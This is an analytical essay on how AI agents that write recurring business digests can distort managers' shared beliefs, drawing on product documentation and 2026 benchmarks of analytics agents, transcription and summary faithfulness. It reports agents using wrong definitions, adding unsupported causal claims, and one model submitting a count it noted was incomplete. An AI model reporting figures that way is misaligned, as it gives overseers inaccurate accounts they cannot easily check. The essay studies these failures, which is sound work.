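# How recurring AI-written summaries shape what an organisation believes about itself

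## The digest, the record and what managers believe

A recurring digest is a summary of an organisation's own activity that an AI agent writes on a regular schedule. The agent is a language model with access to other software, so it can fetch figures, write about them and post the result without a person operating it. Digests commonly cover revenue, the health of customer accounts or the work of teams, and managers receive them by email or in a chat channel. Each production of a digest is called a run, so a weekly digest has one run a week. The agent draws on the record, which is the data and documents the organisation stores, such as invoices, customer notes, support tickets and meeting transcripts.

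A manager who reads the digest but not the record learns about the firm secondhand. If the digest errs in the same direction every week, the manager's idea of the firm may become less and less accurate. Whether that happens depends on how the software produces the text and on what readers do with it.

### What the digests contain

Tableau Pulse, part of a business-analytics package that Salesforce owns, sends managers updates on the metrics they follow. Analysts define the metrics, such as sales or churn (the loss of customers), and the updates arrive by Slack and email, weekly by default according to Tableau's user guide. They mostly describe how far a metric has moved since the last period or the same period last year, how it is trending, which regions or products contribute most to it, and whether it lies outside its usual range. A language model writes a short plain-language overview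 at the top. General-purpose agents can do similar work. OpenAI's *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (2026) lists a "Weekly Metrics Reporter", built by the company's own staff, that pulls data every Friday, draws charts, writes the summary and shares the report with the team.

Customer health is a more subjective topic. Staircase AI, a Gainsight product, collects a firm's emails, meetings, support tickets and Slack messages with its customers and turns them into summaries, scores and warnings. According to *Staircase Ai FAQs*, by Gainsight employee rajasekhar_parasu (2026), each account's summary is updated twice a day, at 8 AM and 8 PM UTC. The engagement score counts only interactions the customer initiates. For the sentiment score, an AI classifies each message as positive, neutral or negative, and recent messages carry more weight. Support tickets are often classified as negative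 even when the customer writes calmly, because they describe problems, and each firm chooses whether to include them. HubSpot's *Set up and use the customer health agent* (2026) describes a similar assessment, with a risk grade and, for accounts graded "at-risk", an example plan for keeping the customer. A user can run the agent on demand, or an administrator can automate it.

Linear, a tool in which software teams track their projects, uses AI both to draft project updates and to summarise them. *Agent assisted project updates* (2026) describes an agent that reviews the changes since the last update, checks the linked Slack channel and drafts a new update for a person to edit and publish. *Pulse* (2025) describes a personal AI summary of project updates, which each user gets daily or weekly as text or a short audio recording. Users may therefore get an AI summary of an update that another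 AI drafted.

### The steps of a run

These products have quite different designs, but every run has the same five steps: query, select, write, store and read.

The query fetches material from the firm's systems. In Relay.app's *Customer Health Monitoring*, a template for automating a weekly customer brief, the workflow runs at nine every Monday. It takes the accounts that are up for renewal from the customer database, then pulls each one's product usage and recent support tickets. It leaves out accounts that are not yet up for renewal, whatever is happening to them. Staircase takes in less than its list of inputs suggests. According to rajasekhar_parasu, it excludes emails between colleagues and tickets that a support agent files on a customer's behalf, and it cannot summarise a meeting that nobody recorded or transcribed. So if a customer complains to an engineer in an unrecorded phone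 call and the engineer emails the account manager about it, the complaint does not reach Staircase. A better language model would not help, because the model never receives the text.

Tableau documents in unusual detail how Pulse selects findings for its written overview. Ordinary statistical routines, with no language model involved, first detect facts about each metric, and the software then ranks those facts by their impact on the metric's value. Of the dozen or so kinds of finding that Pulse can detect, only two are candidates for the overview: change from one period to the next, and values outside the expected range. A warning that a few customers or products supply half or more of a total is not a candidate, though a manager can see it on the metric's own page if an analyst has left it switched on. Readers also influence the selection. They can rate findings with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down,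 which by default affects what they see later, and they can mute a metric to remove it from their overview.

Then the model writes the summary. Salesforce's *Developing reliable LLM-powered insight summarization for Tableau Pulse* describes how the company's researchers built the overview before its general release in early 2024. When they gave a language model the top three findings as raw values, it often altered, omitted or repeated facts. It also merged findings about the same metric over different time spans. They reduced these errors by using templates to turn each finding into a sentence, then having the model summarise the sentences. Those models are now several generations old, but the design is still informative because it leaves the model as little as possible to work out. Relay.app's template gives the model more to do, with one call to Claude, Anthropic's model, to score each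 account's health and another to draft the brief.

Storing a digest puts it among the firm's documents. Notion's *Weekly status reporter*, an agent that searches a team's pages and Slack conversations for progress, risks and decisions, saves each report as a new page in the workspace. Staircase can copy its summaries into the customer database, cut to 1,000 characters. According to Gainsight's *Staircase Newsletter August 2026* (2026), Staircase's findings are now also available there as data fields, which staff can use to build reports and trigger automatic tasks. OpenAI's agents keep a memory of what they have learned. In each case a later run may draw on the output of an earlier one, and would then produce a chained digest instead of one written from the records alone.

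Several makers call for a person to review the summary before others read it. In Relay.app's template, a team lead must approve the brief before it goes to the channel. The agent in Notion's *Automate weekly reporting* tags team members to review and edit their own sections. Microsoft's *Decide which parts of your team’s project update to automate* advises that people remain responsible for validating and approving any update that goes to leadership. The status reporter also links back to its sources so that readers can verify details. Product pages cannot show how much of this checking takes place.

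### Four layers and three gaps

A hypothetical firm has 400 business customers and $2.0 million in monthly recurring revenue, the subscription income it expects to repeat each month. The average customer pays $5,000 a month. Every Monday morning, an agent sends the same digest of revenue, customer health and team activity to all 12 of the firm's managers.

A customer that pays $20,000 a month has decided to leave. Its operations director hints at this on a call with the account manager, who mistakes it for haggling. We can describe what happens to this news in four layers.

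| Layer | What it consists of | In this case |
|---|---|---|
| The facts | What is true of the organisation | The customer will not renew |
| The record | What the organisation has stored | A note: "Good call. Some questions on price. Renews in March." |
| The digest | What the agent wrote from the record | "This quarter's renewals are on track." |
| The belief | What managers take to be true | No large customer is about to leave |

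The account manager's misreading kept the decision out of the record, so no agent working from the note could have recovered it. The digest then left out the questions about price, and its "on track" was a stronger claim than the note supported. Leaving out the price questions is an omission if they would have changed a manager's answer to something the manager needed to settle. Overstating the note is a failure of faithfulness. A claim is faithful if the source the agent received supports it, whether or not that source is right. A claim is accurate if it agrees with the facts, so a perfectly faithful sentence about this customer would still have been inaccurate. What managers believed also differed from the digest, because they read a sentence about one quarter's renewals and remembered it as a statement about all large customers.

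Each gap can occur without the other two, and the errors can also cancel out. Suppose the correct total is $2.0 million, but the billing system still counts a cancelled subscription and shows $2.02 million. If the digest rounds this to $2.0 million, the managers believe the right figure by accident. Anyone who tested only their beliefs would conclude that the reporting process worked.

The later layers also change the earlier ones. A stored digest becomes part of the record, and managers act on what they believe, which changes the facts. If they think the $20,000 customer is safe, they may move the account manager to another account, which gives the customer another reason to leave.

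### An older problem

All of this can happen without a computer. March and Simon (1993), in *Organizations*, first published in 1958, called the general process "uncertainty absorption". Someone in an organisation draws an inference from a body of evidence and passes on the inference instead of the evidence. The next person up receives the conclusion without the doubts that surrounded it and, unable to inspect the evidence, has little to go on except trust in the sender.

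In the example firm without an agent, the account manager would tell the head of customer success that the renewal looked likely. The head of customer success, with thirty such reports to combine, would tell the chief executive that renewals were on track, which is the same sentence that appears in the digest. People, like software, have to absorb uncertainty because nobody at the top could read everything, and an organisation that passed all its evidence upward would have no use for middle ranks. So replacing evidence with inference is not in itself an objection to a digest. The digest should be compared with the human report it displaces, which also had faults.

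An agent can link to every source, as Notion's does, while a head of department rarely links to any. But the chief executive can ask how sure the head of department is, and the head of department may remember an awkward pause on a call that a sentiment score of "neutral" would miss, because the score is based only on the messages that the query returned.

### The shared picture

What managers can take for granted in a meeting matters more to the firm as a whole than what any one of them thinks. The shared picture is the set of beliefs about the organisation that its managers hold in common and rely on when they act together. They hold a belief in common when most of them have it and each expects the others to have it too. They rely on it when they use it in a joint decision, such as a budget or a hiring plan, without first checking that it is true. Drift is a growing gap between the shared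 picture and the facts.

The shared picture is distinct from both managers' private beliefs and the record, which includes the official accounts. If the account manager comes to suspect that the $20,000 customer is leaving and tells no one, that manager's beliefs have improved without changing the shared picture. The shared picture also stays the same when the finance team updates the accounts to write off $30,000 of unpaid invoices at the end of the month and nobody outside finance opens the accounts.

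The harder distinction is between what managers believe and what they accept as a group. The philosopher Margaret Gilbert drew it in *Modelling collective belief* (1987). She proposes that a group believes something when its members have jointly accepted it, committing themselves together to letting it stand as the group's view. She rejects the "summative" account, on which a group believes something when most of its members do. A more careful version of that account adds that the members must know this about one another. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Intentionality* gives her counterexample to the careful version. A company's dress code committee and its telephone system committee happen to have the same members. All of them think that a certain garment is wrong for the office, and all of them know that the others think so. The summative account then attributes this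 opinion to the telephone committee as well, which seems absurd.

A group can therefore believe something that none of its members believes. Andersen (2017), writing on how collective beliefs can slow change in science, stresses that such a commitment forms easily, because members need only express a willingness to let the view stand. If a member later breaks the commitment, the others are entitled to rebuke that member. Andersen also quotes Gilbert, who writes that the commitment can go as far as "inhibiting one from pursuing spontaneous doubt about the group view".

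The shared picture is closer to the summative account, with reliance added. Reliance distinguishes the two committees, because the people on the telephone committee do not rely on their views about clothing when they decide about telephones. The shared picture deliberately leaves out the obligations that interest Gilbert, because drift is a matter of people being wrong, which depends on what they think.

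A second line of work, by the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit, shows why we can't simply infer a group's position from its members' opinions. Pettit's *Groups with Minds of Their Own* uses a case from the legal scholars Kornhauser and Sager, in which three judges must grant a retrial if the earlier trial used inadmissible evidence or if the appellant was forced to confess.

The first judge finds that the evidence was inadmissible but the confession was voluntary. The second finds that the evidence was admissible but the confession was involuntary. The third finds nothing wrong with either. Two of the three judges therefore favour a retrial, but only one judge supports each ground for it.

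Three judges must order a retrial if either of two grounds holds. One judge accepts only the first ground, one accepts only the second, and one accepts neither. The appellant gets a retrial if the judges vote on the outcome, but not if they vote on each ground and let the outcome follow. Three managers can be inconsistent as a group in the same way when they judge whether an account is at risk, with "usage has fallen" and "our main contact has left" as the two grounds. List and Pettit conclude that a rational group's judgement on a question cannot in general depend only on what its members think about that question, and must also take account of their views on connected questions.

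A group therefore needs some procedure for arriving at a position. List, in *Collective Wisdom*, mentions votes, rules of deliberation and any other mechanism by which a group can deliver a joint report. A Monday digest looks rather like a joint report, though managers may not have contributed any judgement to it. Researchers dispute how far the formal theory fits real groups. Alexander and Morley (2021), in *Accounting for groups*, argue that the axioms in List and Pettit's 2011 book *Group Agency* are not natural either as descriptions of how groups judge or as norms for how they should. The shared picture does not depend on how this dispute is settled, because it requires only that 12 people have overlapping beliefs, not that they form a group mind.

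The definition is hard to apply when managers all use a figure that none of them believes. Suppose the digest has projected for months that 95% of customers, or 380 of the 400, will renew this year. All 12 managers budget on that basis, but each privately expects something nearer 90%, or 360. The difference of 20 customers is worth $100,000 a month at the average price, or 5% of revenue.

By the definition, the 95% figure is not part of the shared picture, because the managers do not believe it. It is an accepted position, in something like Gilbert's sense. That classification seems right, but the firm still overspends exactly as if everyone believed the figure. Someone who inspected only the budget would wrongly conclude that the managers believed it. A confidential poll would show that they don't, but would miss the error in the budget, so both the budget and the managers' private beliefs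 need to be monitored.

It also matters what the managers think their colleagues believe. If each knows that the others also doubt the figure, it is a convention, and one frank remark in a meeting could end it. If each supposes that the other 11 believe it, they do share a false belief, but about their colleagues rather than the customers. They all stay silent because each expects to be the only doubter. This arrangement may not last. A manager who joins next year will find 95% in every plan and hear no doubts about it, and after enough such arrivals the figure would become part of the shared picture after all.

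### The argument in outline

With these terms in place, the case for concern about recurring digests comes to four premises and a conclusion.

1. Managers learn about the firm largely from digests.
2. Digests err in systematic directions.
3. The errors in one run survive into later runs.
4. Neither the readers nor the ordinary course of business corrects them.

Therefore, the shared picture drifts away from the facts and the managers do not notice.

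Without the first premise, a bad digest would be only one of many sources managers draw on. The second, that errors lean one way, matters because random errors would tend to cancel out over a year of weekly digests. The third makes the gap grow. If the agent started afresh each week and always overstated renewals by two points, the managers would be wrong by two points in December, just as they were in January. The fourth rules out correction by a customer who cancels, an invoice that goes unpaid or an account manager who reads the digest and objects.

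## Wrong figures and wrong records

Before an agent writes a digest, it chooses which record to read, how to define each figure and which dates to count. If it gets one of these wrong, the digest can match the query results and still be inaccurate, so comparing the two won't reveal the mistake. Many of these errors also skew a figure in the same direction every time, as the second premise requires.

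### What "retention" means

The example firm starts a month with $2.00 million in monthly recurring revenue. During the month it loses $70,000 from customers who leave or move to cheaper plans, and gains $90,000 from existing customers who upgrade. Gross retention counts only the losses, so it is $1.93 million divided by $2.00 million, or 96.5%. Net retention also counts the upgrades, so it is $2.02 million divided by $2.00 million, or 101.0%. Neither includes revenue from new customers.

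The two monthly rates differ by 4.5 points. If they hold for a year, they compound 12 times, and the yearly results differ widely.

| Measure | One month | Same rate for 12 months | What remains of $2.00 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gross retention | 96.5% | about 65% | $1.30 million, before any upgrades |
| Net retention | 101.0% | about 113% | $2.25 million |

The gross figure shows that about a third of today's revenue will be gone in a year unless upgrades replace it, while the net figure shows that existing customers are worth more every month. Both are correct, so a digest that reports "retention" without defining it can support opposite beliefs about the same firm.

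The firm could also use the word for the share of customers it kept, instead of the share of dollars. If four of its 400 customers left and downgrades made up the rest of the $70,000, that figure would be 99.0%. A manager who mistakes the monthly 96.5% for an annual figure will think the firm loses 3.5% of its revenue in a year, when it loses about ten times as much.

A claim about retention can't be accurate or inaccurate until someone defines the term. Suppose the managers have agreed that "retention" means gross retention, but the agent reads a database field that holds the net figure. "Retention was 101.0%" is then faithful, because the field contains that number, but inaccurate, because it is 4.5 points too high. Upgrades can only add revenue, so net retention is never lower than gross, and an agent that reports net as gross will overstate retention in every period in which anyone upgrades.

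### Who counts as a member

The most detailed evidence on how agents pick records comes from *Argo-Bench* (Tomitsuka, Raayatsanati and colleagues, 2026), which tested agents on a simulated food delivery company in New York City. The researchers, who work at the company TextQL, simulated 81 million orders for 2024 and exported the delivery company's books to a database of 235 tables and 7.5 billion rows. They graded the agents against the simulator's own record of what had happened, which the agents could not see. The 210 tasks included fraud investigations, forecasts and dashboards, and a task counted as solved if the agent scored at least 95 out of 100. The best of the 14 models tested, Claude Opus 5.5, solved 34.8% of the tasks.

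One task was to work out whether discount offers had been worthwhile, with separate answers for members of the company's subscription programme and for other customers. The database records membership in a contract, which has start and end dates, and in a billing history, which logs each charge, failed payment and cancellation. When the company can't charge a member's card, the benefits continue for seven days and then stop. But the company cancels the contract only about three weeks after the failed charge, so for about two weeks the contract looks active although the customer is no longer a member.

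The researchers ran the task 47 times, once for each combination of a model and a level of reasoning effort. The correct number of offers sent to members was 861,125. In 24 of the runs, the agent worked out membership from the contract dates. Half of these runs stopped counting membership at the date of termination and overcounted the offers by 7,664 (0.9%). The other half ignored terminations and overcounted by 36,824 (4.3%). Only three runs published the right table, one each by Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, all at the highest effort setting. In each, the agent rebuilt membership from the billing history and then compared the result with the orders on which the company had applied a member's benefit.

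An overcount of 0.9% would hardly matter in a total, but the dashboard compared small groups, and the milder rule changed the size of one group by 27%. The rule also reversed the sign of one of the 31 comparisons among members, so an offer that made money would appear to lose it, or vice versa.

Contracts outlast membership, so a weekly digest that used either rule would overstate the number of members every week. The overcount would probably be largest when many payments were failing, which is when a manager would most need the right number.

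Some of the failed runs came close. Claude Sonnet 5.5, at its second-highest effort setting, found 1,363 orders on a single day that its rule assigned to members but that had received no benefit. It traced them to failed payments, but then chose a rule that counted these customers as members until they cancelled. At the same setting, Opus 5.5 confirmed that 99.9% of the orders with a benefit fell inside the membership periods it had constructed, but this check cannot detect people wrongly counted as members.

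### What the database could supply

In another task, the agents had to count the location reports that couriers' phones had sent. The app reports an idle courier's position every half hour, but the database keeps only the hourly reports. Forty-six of 47 runs got the count wrong. Twenty-nine of them, from several models, gave the same figure for January, 13,575,751. That was the number of reports stored, but the app had sent 14,541,453. GPT-6 Astra noticed the gap, wrote that its count did not establish how many reports the app had sent, and submitted the count anyway. When several models agree on a figure, it may be because they read the same incomplete record.

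Vague wording caused a different pattern of errors. When asked how many orders the company had turned away because kitchens were full, the agents gave 12,580 for January in 27 runs and 1,531 in the other 20. The correct number was 5,811. The question did not specify whether the restaurant or the delivery platform had refused the orders. When Tomitsuka and colleagues added that it was the platform, 18 of 47 runs succeeded, where none had before. An undefined term can therefore make a digest's figure too high or too low, depending on how its agent interprets the term.

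Choosing the wrong date can be harder to detect. One dashboard had to show how much merchant money the company had withheld and for how long. GPT-6 Astra correctly dated each payment by the day the company made it, while Opus 5.5 used the day it cleared the bank. Payments clear after the company makes them, so this error always lengthens the measured delay, and Opus's measure of money withheld over time was 7.3% higher than Astra's. Their year-end balances matched to the cent, so an accountant who reconciled only that balance would not find the error.

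Across all 36 dashboard tasks, agents published 1,750 tables in the required format, and 1,171 (66.9%) had wrong values. One wrong cell was enough to fail a table, and the figure pools every model at every effort level. At its highest effort level, Opus 5.5 averaged 84.6 out of 100 on the dashboard tasks, while the older and cheaper Claude Haiku 4.5 scored zero. A firm that uses the strongest model should therefore expect a failure rate below 66.9%, but a reader still couldn't identify the wrong tables by their format.

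The simulated database was in one respect easier than a real one, because it gave the agent fewer wrong records to choose from. The researchers deliberately left out old tables that contradict newer ones, and the consultants who advised them named this as the biggest difference from their clients' systems. The researchers also acknowledge that the membership programme rests on weakly grounded assumptions, and they do not offer their scores as estimates for a real company.

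People misread databases too. Tomitsuka and colleagues cite a 2026 audit of two well-known sets of database questions, which found errors in 62.8% and 52.8% of the published answer queries. The most common cause was annotators misreading the data or its structure, even though they were writing answer keys for AI tests and had good reason to be careful.

### Facts the obvious record does not hold

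Sometimes the record that seems to answer a question is wrong or incomplete, and the right answer is somewhere else. In *Era by Eon*, Gruenbaum, Porat and colleagues (2026) designed eight questions of this kind about a fictional financial technology company with 250 customers. Agents answering them could search simulated versions of the company's business software, including its sales system, support desk, recorded calls and documents.

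In one question, a customer has dropped a planned purchase. The salesperson chose a timing-related reason from a fixed list in the sales system, but on a recorded call someone at the customer blames an outage. In another, a customer's contract shows a service credit (a discount for poor service) of zero, but a salesperson had promised on a call to take off five percentage points for each month in which the customer opened an urgent support ticket, up to 15. The customer had opened urgent tickets in four different months, so the company owed a credit of 15%. A digest that accurately copied the contract field would understate what the company owed.

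The researchers combined six models with two agent programs, one of which could run code, and gave each of the 12 agents three attempts at every question. The best agent, built on Claude Fable 5.1, was right in 18 of 24 attempts. The researchers give a 95% interval of 55.1% to 88.0%, which assumes that the attempts are independent, but this agent answered six questions correctly all three times and two questions wrongly all three times. Using the same formula with a sample of eight questions instead of 24 attempts gives an interval of about 41% to 93%. Four of the six models got no more than six of 24 attempts right with either program.

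For recurring digests, the repeated failures are more informative than the average. The two questions the best agent failed both required it to pick one of several similar records. One asked which engineer had the most unfinished roadmap work, where an abandoned project and its live replacement both held plausible answers. The other asked which of several renewal proposals a customer had signed. Across 72 attempts, the 12 agents answered these questions correctly only once. The agents built on the two strongest models searched less on these questions than on any others, and they never declined to answer. Gruenbaum and colleagues think the pattern fits an agent that finds a plausible value in the record the question names and then stops. If so, a weekly workload report that counted the abandoned project would repeat the error every week until someone told the agent which project was live.

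Better calculation does not seem to solve the problem. On 27 other questions, whose rules were all written down, the four strongest models each got between 22 and 25 right when they could run code. On the eight questions with a missing fact, GPT-6 Astra got 12 attempts right with code and 13 without.

All of this comes from one generated company, and the researchers did not measure how well people would do with the same systems. A human reporter would have the advantage of prior knowledge, which they did not test. The account manager who was on the call about the outage may remember it, and employees tend to learn in their first weeks which project is live. But that account manager may also have entered "timing" in the sales system as the reason for the lost deal. If salespeople regularly prefer that reason to a more embarrassing one, a weekly count of why deals were lost will understate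 outages every week. The researchers planted the contradiction in the benchmark, so it can't show how often this happens in real firms.

### Names and numbers from meetings

Digests of team activity often draw on meeting transcripts, which may already be wrong when the agent opens them. In *OSynth*, Porada, Tripathi and colleagues (2026) at the transcription company Otter.ai measured how much of a meeting gets lost. They generated meetings of fictional organisations, with synthetic voices, emails and slides, and scored two systems on 238 of them, one using OpenAI models and the other using Google's Gemini models. Each system processed the meetings first from the audio alone and later with extra material, including emails, slides, a list of names and a voice sample for each speaker.

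| Share correct | OpenAI, audio only | OpenAI, with extra material | Gemini, audio only | Gemini, with extra material |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers and dates | 68.0% | 88.3% | 96.0% | 97.5% |
| Technical terms | 68.4% | 77.8% | 80.9% | 84.1% |
| Person assigned to each task | 48.5% | 69.0% | 6.9% | 63.0% |
| Same name for a person across meetings | 22.0% | 47.6% | 26.5% | 34.9% |

The two systems' scores for task assignment are not comparable, because the researchers gave the OpenAI system credit for partly correct names but required exact matches from Gemini.

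Working from audio alone, the OpenAI system changed a supplier's part in a summary from "Sonitec SN7142" to "Sony Tech SN714". It assigned Darren's task to "Ryan", though nobody in the meeting had that name. An engineer named Devon Ashby became "Bevan" in one meeting and "Devin" in another two days later.

A digest that faithfully listed tasks by person would put Devon's work under Bevan and Devin and show nothing for Devon. The wrong name changes from meeting to meeting, but the error always reduces Devon's apparent workload. Mistakes in numbers are less predictable. A misheard date can be too early or too late, so those errors may roughly cancel out, but any total that depends on catching every number mentioned will tend to be too low.

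Giving the OpenAI system its own output from earlier meetings barely helped. Its share of correct numbers and dates rose from 68.0% to 69.5%, and it named people no more consistently than before. The larger gains came from the emails, slides, name lists and voice samples, which were independent of its earlier mistakes.

Porada and colleagues do not claim that their figures apply to real recordings, and synthetic speech is paced more evenly than natural speech. Their systems also used GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 models, which are older than the strongest models in the food delivery tests. The gap between the two systems on numbers and dates suggests that a firm's choice of transcription software may matter as much as its choice of model for writing the digest.

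### Whether the next run makes the same choice

An agent's mistake skews figures in the same direction all year only if the agent keeps making it. In *Evaluating Enterprise Analytics Agents*, Kolli, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether mistakes recur at a large online marketplace. They asked the company's internal analytics agent 50 business questions, each three times with a faster model and three times with a more capable one, and recorded the steps of all 300 runs.

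Their list of failure types includes misreading the question, using the wrong source or metric definition, choosing the wrong time window, skipping a required step of the analysis, and making unsupported claims, which happens later, when the model writes the text. On the finance questions, where experts had specified the proper method, the more capable model failed to use the prescribed table in 15 of 30 runs. In one of these runs, its revenue figures were within about 0.3% of the expected ones. Anyone who checked only the figures that day would have accepted them, but two different tables won't necessarily stay so close.

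The more capable model was also inconsistent. On 41 of the 50 questions, it changed the tables it used or its interpretation of the question between runs. On eight more, it kept the same interpretation but gave different values. Only one question got a stable answer. The faster model gave no stable answers, though it also refused early in 73% of its runs. Using a different table doesn't always change the answer, so 41 is not a count of errors. The study covers a single company and doesn't identify the models.

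This partly counts against the second premise. If an agent makes its choices afresh every Monday, some of its errors will vary from week to week instead of consistently going in one direction. But inconsistent choices cause another problem, because much of what digests report is change. An agent that used gross retention one week and net retention the next would report a rise from 96.5% to 101.0%, and managers could mistake the switch for a recovery even though customers' behaviour had not changed.

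The obvious remedy is to write the definitions down. In *UniDataAgent*, Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe a system at the telecommunications company China Unicom that stores an approved definition for each metric, along with its database fields and calculation rules. They compared it with an agent that searched the company's documents and worked out the definitions again for each question. On 40 real business questions, the system with fixed definitions answered 38 correctly (95.0%) and the other answered 29 correctly (72.5%).

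Most of the gain was on questions that compared all the provinces or combined several metrics, where correct answers rose from 11 of 18 to all 18. The 22 questions that mainly required finding the right metric and scope are the closest to the retention example, and correct answers there rose only from 18 to 20. The sample is small, and the researchers were testing their own system. That system also checks the units, dates and scope of its results, so definitions may not account for the whole improvement.

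A mistake in a fixed definition also recurs in every digest until someone corrects it. If a firm saved the contract-date rule as its official definition of a member, every digest would overcount members in the same way, and the steady series of figures would give readers little reason to suspect an error. Duan and colleagues recommend that experts approve uncertain or important definitions before the system uses them. Experts can inspect a stored definition, and correcting it once corrects every later run. If an agent chose its tables afresh each time, they would have to review each answer separately.

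## Faithfulness to the source

Even if the agent has found the right records and applied the right definitions, the model can introduce errors into the digest when it turns this material into prose. Researchers usually measure faithfulness by splitting a text into claims, comparing each claim with the source, and calculating the share that the source supports.

### A score of 90%

At the end of June, the example firm's agent writes this digest:

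> The firm began June with 400 customers and $2.00 million in monthly recurring revenue. Upgrades added $90,000, while departures and downgrades took away $70,000. The support team closed 212 tickets, with a median first reply of three hours. Nine accounts renew in July, and two of them have unpaid invoices. Four customers left, down from six in May, because of the new onboarding programme.

The digest makes ten claims, two in each sentence, and the records support nine of them, so it scores 90%. The unsupported claim links the fall in departures to the new onboarding programme the firm introduced in May. The records show that both happened, but not that they were connected.

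The unsupported claim is also the one most likely to change what managers do. Few would act on the number of closed tickets. But if they believe onboarding is keeping customers, they may hire more onboarding staff or take people off renewals to help. The fall in departures might just be chance. If customers leave independently of one another, at an average of five a month, departures will drop by two or more from one month to the next about 31% of the time.

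The claim about onboarding could still be true, because a claim fails the test if the source either contradicts it or doesn't mention it. The test doesn't measure what the agent left out, so a digest containing only the first sentence would score 100%.

The score also depends on how one splits the text. If "four customers left" and "six left in May" count as separate claims, the digest scores 10 out of 11, or 90.9%. If the whole last sentence counts as one claim, it scores 8 out of 9, or 88.9%. If every sentence counts as one unit, it scores 4 out of 5, or 80%. Williams (2026), in *Faithful by Design*, used sentences as the unit when scoring AI summaries of clinical trials. Language models also split text differently. In *A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4o extracted an average of 22.4 factual claims per article and Gemma-27b extracted 14.0. A firm's faithfulness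 score could therefore change when it switches scoring models, even if its digests stay the same.

Summaries can score very high and still contain serious errors. Williams cites a study by Asgari and colleagues in which clinicians checked 12,999 sentences of AI-written clinical summaries. Only 1.47% of the sentences contained invented material, so the text would score above 98%. But the clinicians judged 44% of those errors, or about 84, to be major, meaning that they could affect a patient's diagnosis or care.

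The trial summaries suggest that models are more prone to adding unsupported claims than to misreporting figures. One annotator rated 51 of the baseline outputs on six aspects of faithfulness, from 1 for a clear violation to 3 for full faithfulness. Avoiding unsupported claims had the lowest average, 1.55, although the prompts told the models to use only the trial record. Reporting numerical results correctly averaged 2.29, and handling statistical claims averaged 2.73. The sample is small, with a single annotator, and the models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) are no longer the strongest. Still, the ratings fit the onboarding example, where the model copied every figure correctly and then added its own explanation.

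### Kinds of unfaithful claim

A single score does not distinguish a misspelt name from an invented cause. *From Tokens to Semantics* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) sorts errors in summaries of financial texts into ten types. The researchers, who work at the bank BNY, developed the list to label errors in their tests. The examples below apply it to the hypothetical firm.

| Error | In the record | In the digest |
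|---|---|---|
| Swapped entity | Harlow moved to a cheaper plan and Harwood upgraded | "Harwood moved to a cheaper plan." |
| Wrong number | Departures and downgrades cost $70,000 | "Departures and downgrades cost $77,000." |
| Lost negation | Finance has not approved the discount | "Finance has approved the discount." |
| Confused time | In April the firm announced a price rise for July | "Prices rose in April." |
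| Invented cause | Departures fell, and the firm had new onboarding | "Departures fell because of new onboarding." |
| Unsupported inference | Harlow's logins fell by 12% | "Harlow is losing interest in the product." |
| Invented detail | An unnamed large customer asked about leaving | "Harlow asked about leaving." |
| Merged claims | Sales hired in Leeds, and support hired in Porto | "Sales and support hired in Leeds and Porto." |
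| Dropped qualifier | Harwood may renew, subject to legal review | "Harwood will renew." |
| Over-generalisation | Satisfaction rose among small customers in Canada | "Customer satisfaction rose." |

To provoke these errors, Pawar and colleagues had a language model write fictional financial texts of about 500 words, each with a particular trap. Some contained several banks with similar names and interleaved figures. Others had a "not" tucked into a subordinate clause, or described two events side by side with no causal link. Business records contain many of the same traps by accident. Customer lists are full of similar names, and a new programme will appear next to a good result in a week's notes because both happened that week.

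The types of error differ in whether they push managers' beliefs in a consistent direction. A swapped name or a wrong number can make an account look better or worse, so these errors may partly cancel out. Invented causes, unsupported inferences, dropped qualifiers and over-generalisations make the text more definite or more sweeping than the record. A manager who reads them every week would come to think the firm understands its customers better than it does. A claim can be too definite and still be pessimistic, as in "Harlow is losing interest".

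Asking the model to write the digest again may not expose the error. Pawar and colleagues sampled several answers to each task and grouped those with similar meanings. Among the financial texts that produced an unfaithful summary, 99% had all their samples in one group, so a firm couldn't rely on obvious disagreement between drafts as a warning. This doesn't prove that the same mistake recurred each time, because the grouping was coarse and could easily have counted two summaries that differed only in one figure as the same.

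### Whether people write better summaries

People write unfaithful summaries too. The most thorough recent comparison of human and AI summaries is *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026), which tested five models: GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Qwen3.5 and Kimi-K2.5. Its five datasets cover Chinese web novels, scientific papers retold for the public, groups of news articles about one event, recorded conference talks, and European Union laws in 24 languages.

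For 1,820 of these sources, three crowd workers each read the source and six summaries in random order, one written by a person and five by the models. The workers didn't know who had written which summary, or that a person had written any of them. They rated each summary from 1 to 5 for informativeness, faithfulness, coherence and conciseness, then ranked all six by overall quality. To select the workers, the researchers had tested 787 candidates against expert judgements and kept 167.

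The human summary ranked above a given model's between 66% and 90% of the time, depending on the model and the dataset. The human summaries led on content, scoring 0.17 to 0.51 points higher on average for informativeness and faithfulness. On coherence, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.13 to 0.25 points higher than people did. These differences are modest on a five-point scale, but the pattern is a problem for anyone who reads only the digest. Readers can judge how well a summary flows without opening the source, but they need the source to judge its faithfulness, and the two models that scored higher than people on coherence were less faithful.

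Liu and colleagues also had the models judge the summaries, leaving out each model's verdict on its own work. The human summaries did slightly better still, winning 70% to 95% of comparisons. Changing the instructions made little difference. On a smaller set of 120 sources, human summaries beat the model average on faithfulness 68% of the time with the standard prompt, 65% when the models first had to list the main claims and their evidence, and 64% when they had to check and revise their own drafts.

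The researchers illustrated the errors with their own unpublished paper, asking each of the five models to write an abstract for it. The prompt told the models to preserve quantities and add nothing, but the researchers found eight errors, at least one in every abstract. Claude counted eight linguistic measures where the paper has seven. GPT named the wrong model as the closest to human quality. Qwen gave a range of 0.08 to 0.13 for one of the fact-checking methods, although the paper gives no separate range for it. This test covered only one paper, but all of these sentences would look normal in a digest.

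Earlier studies had not found that people wrote better summaries than models. According to Liu and colleagues, Pu and colleagues found in 2023 that people preferred model summaries to human ones, and argued that conventional research on summarisation was no longer necessary. For a 2024 study, Zhang and colleagues commissioned summaries of news stories from professional freelancers, and judges rated the models' summaries as broadly comparable. The models in those studies were much weaker than GPT-5.4, so a decline in the models can't explain why people now do better.

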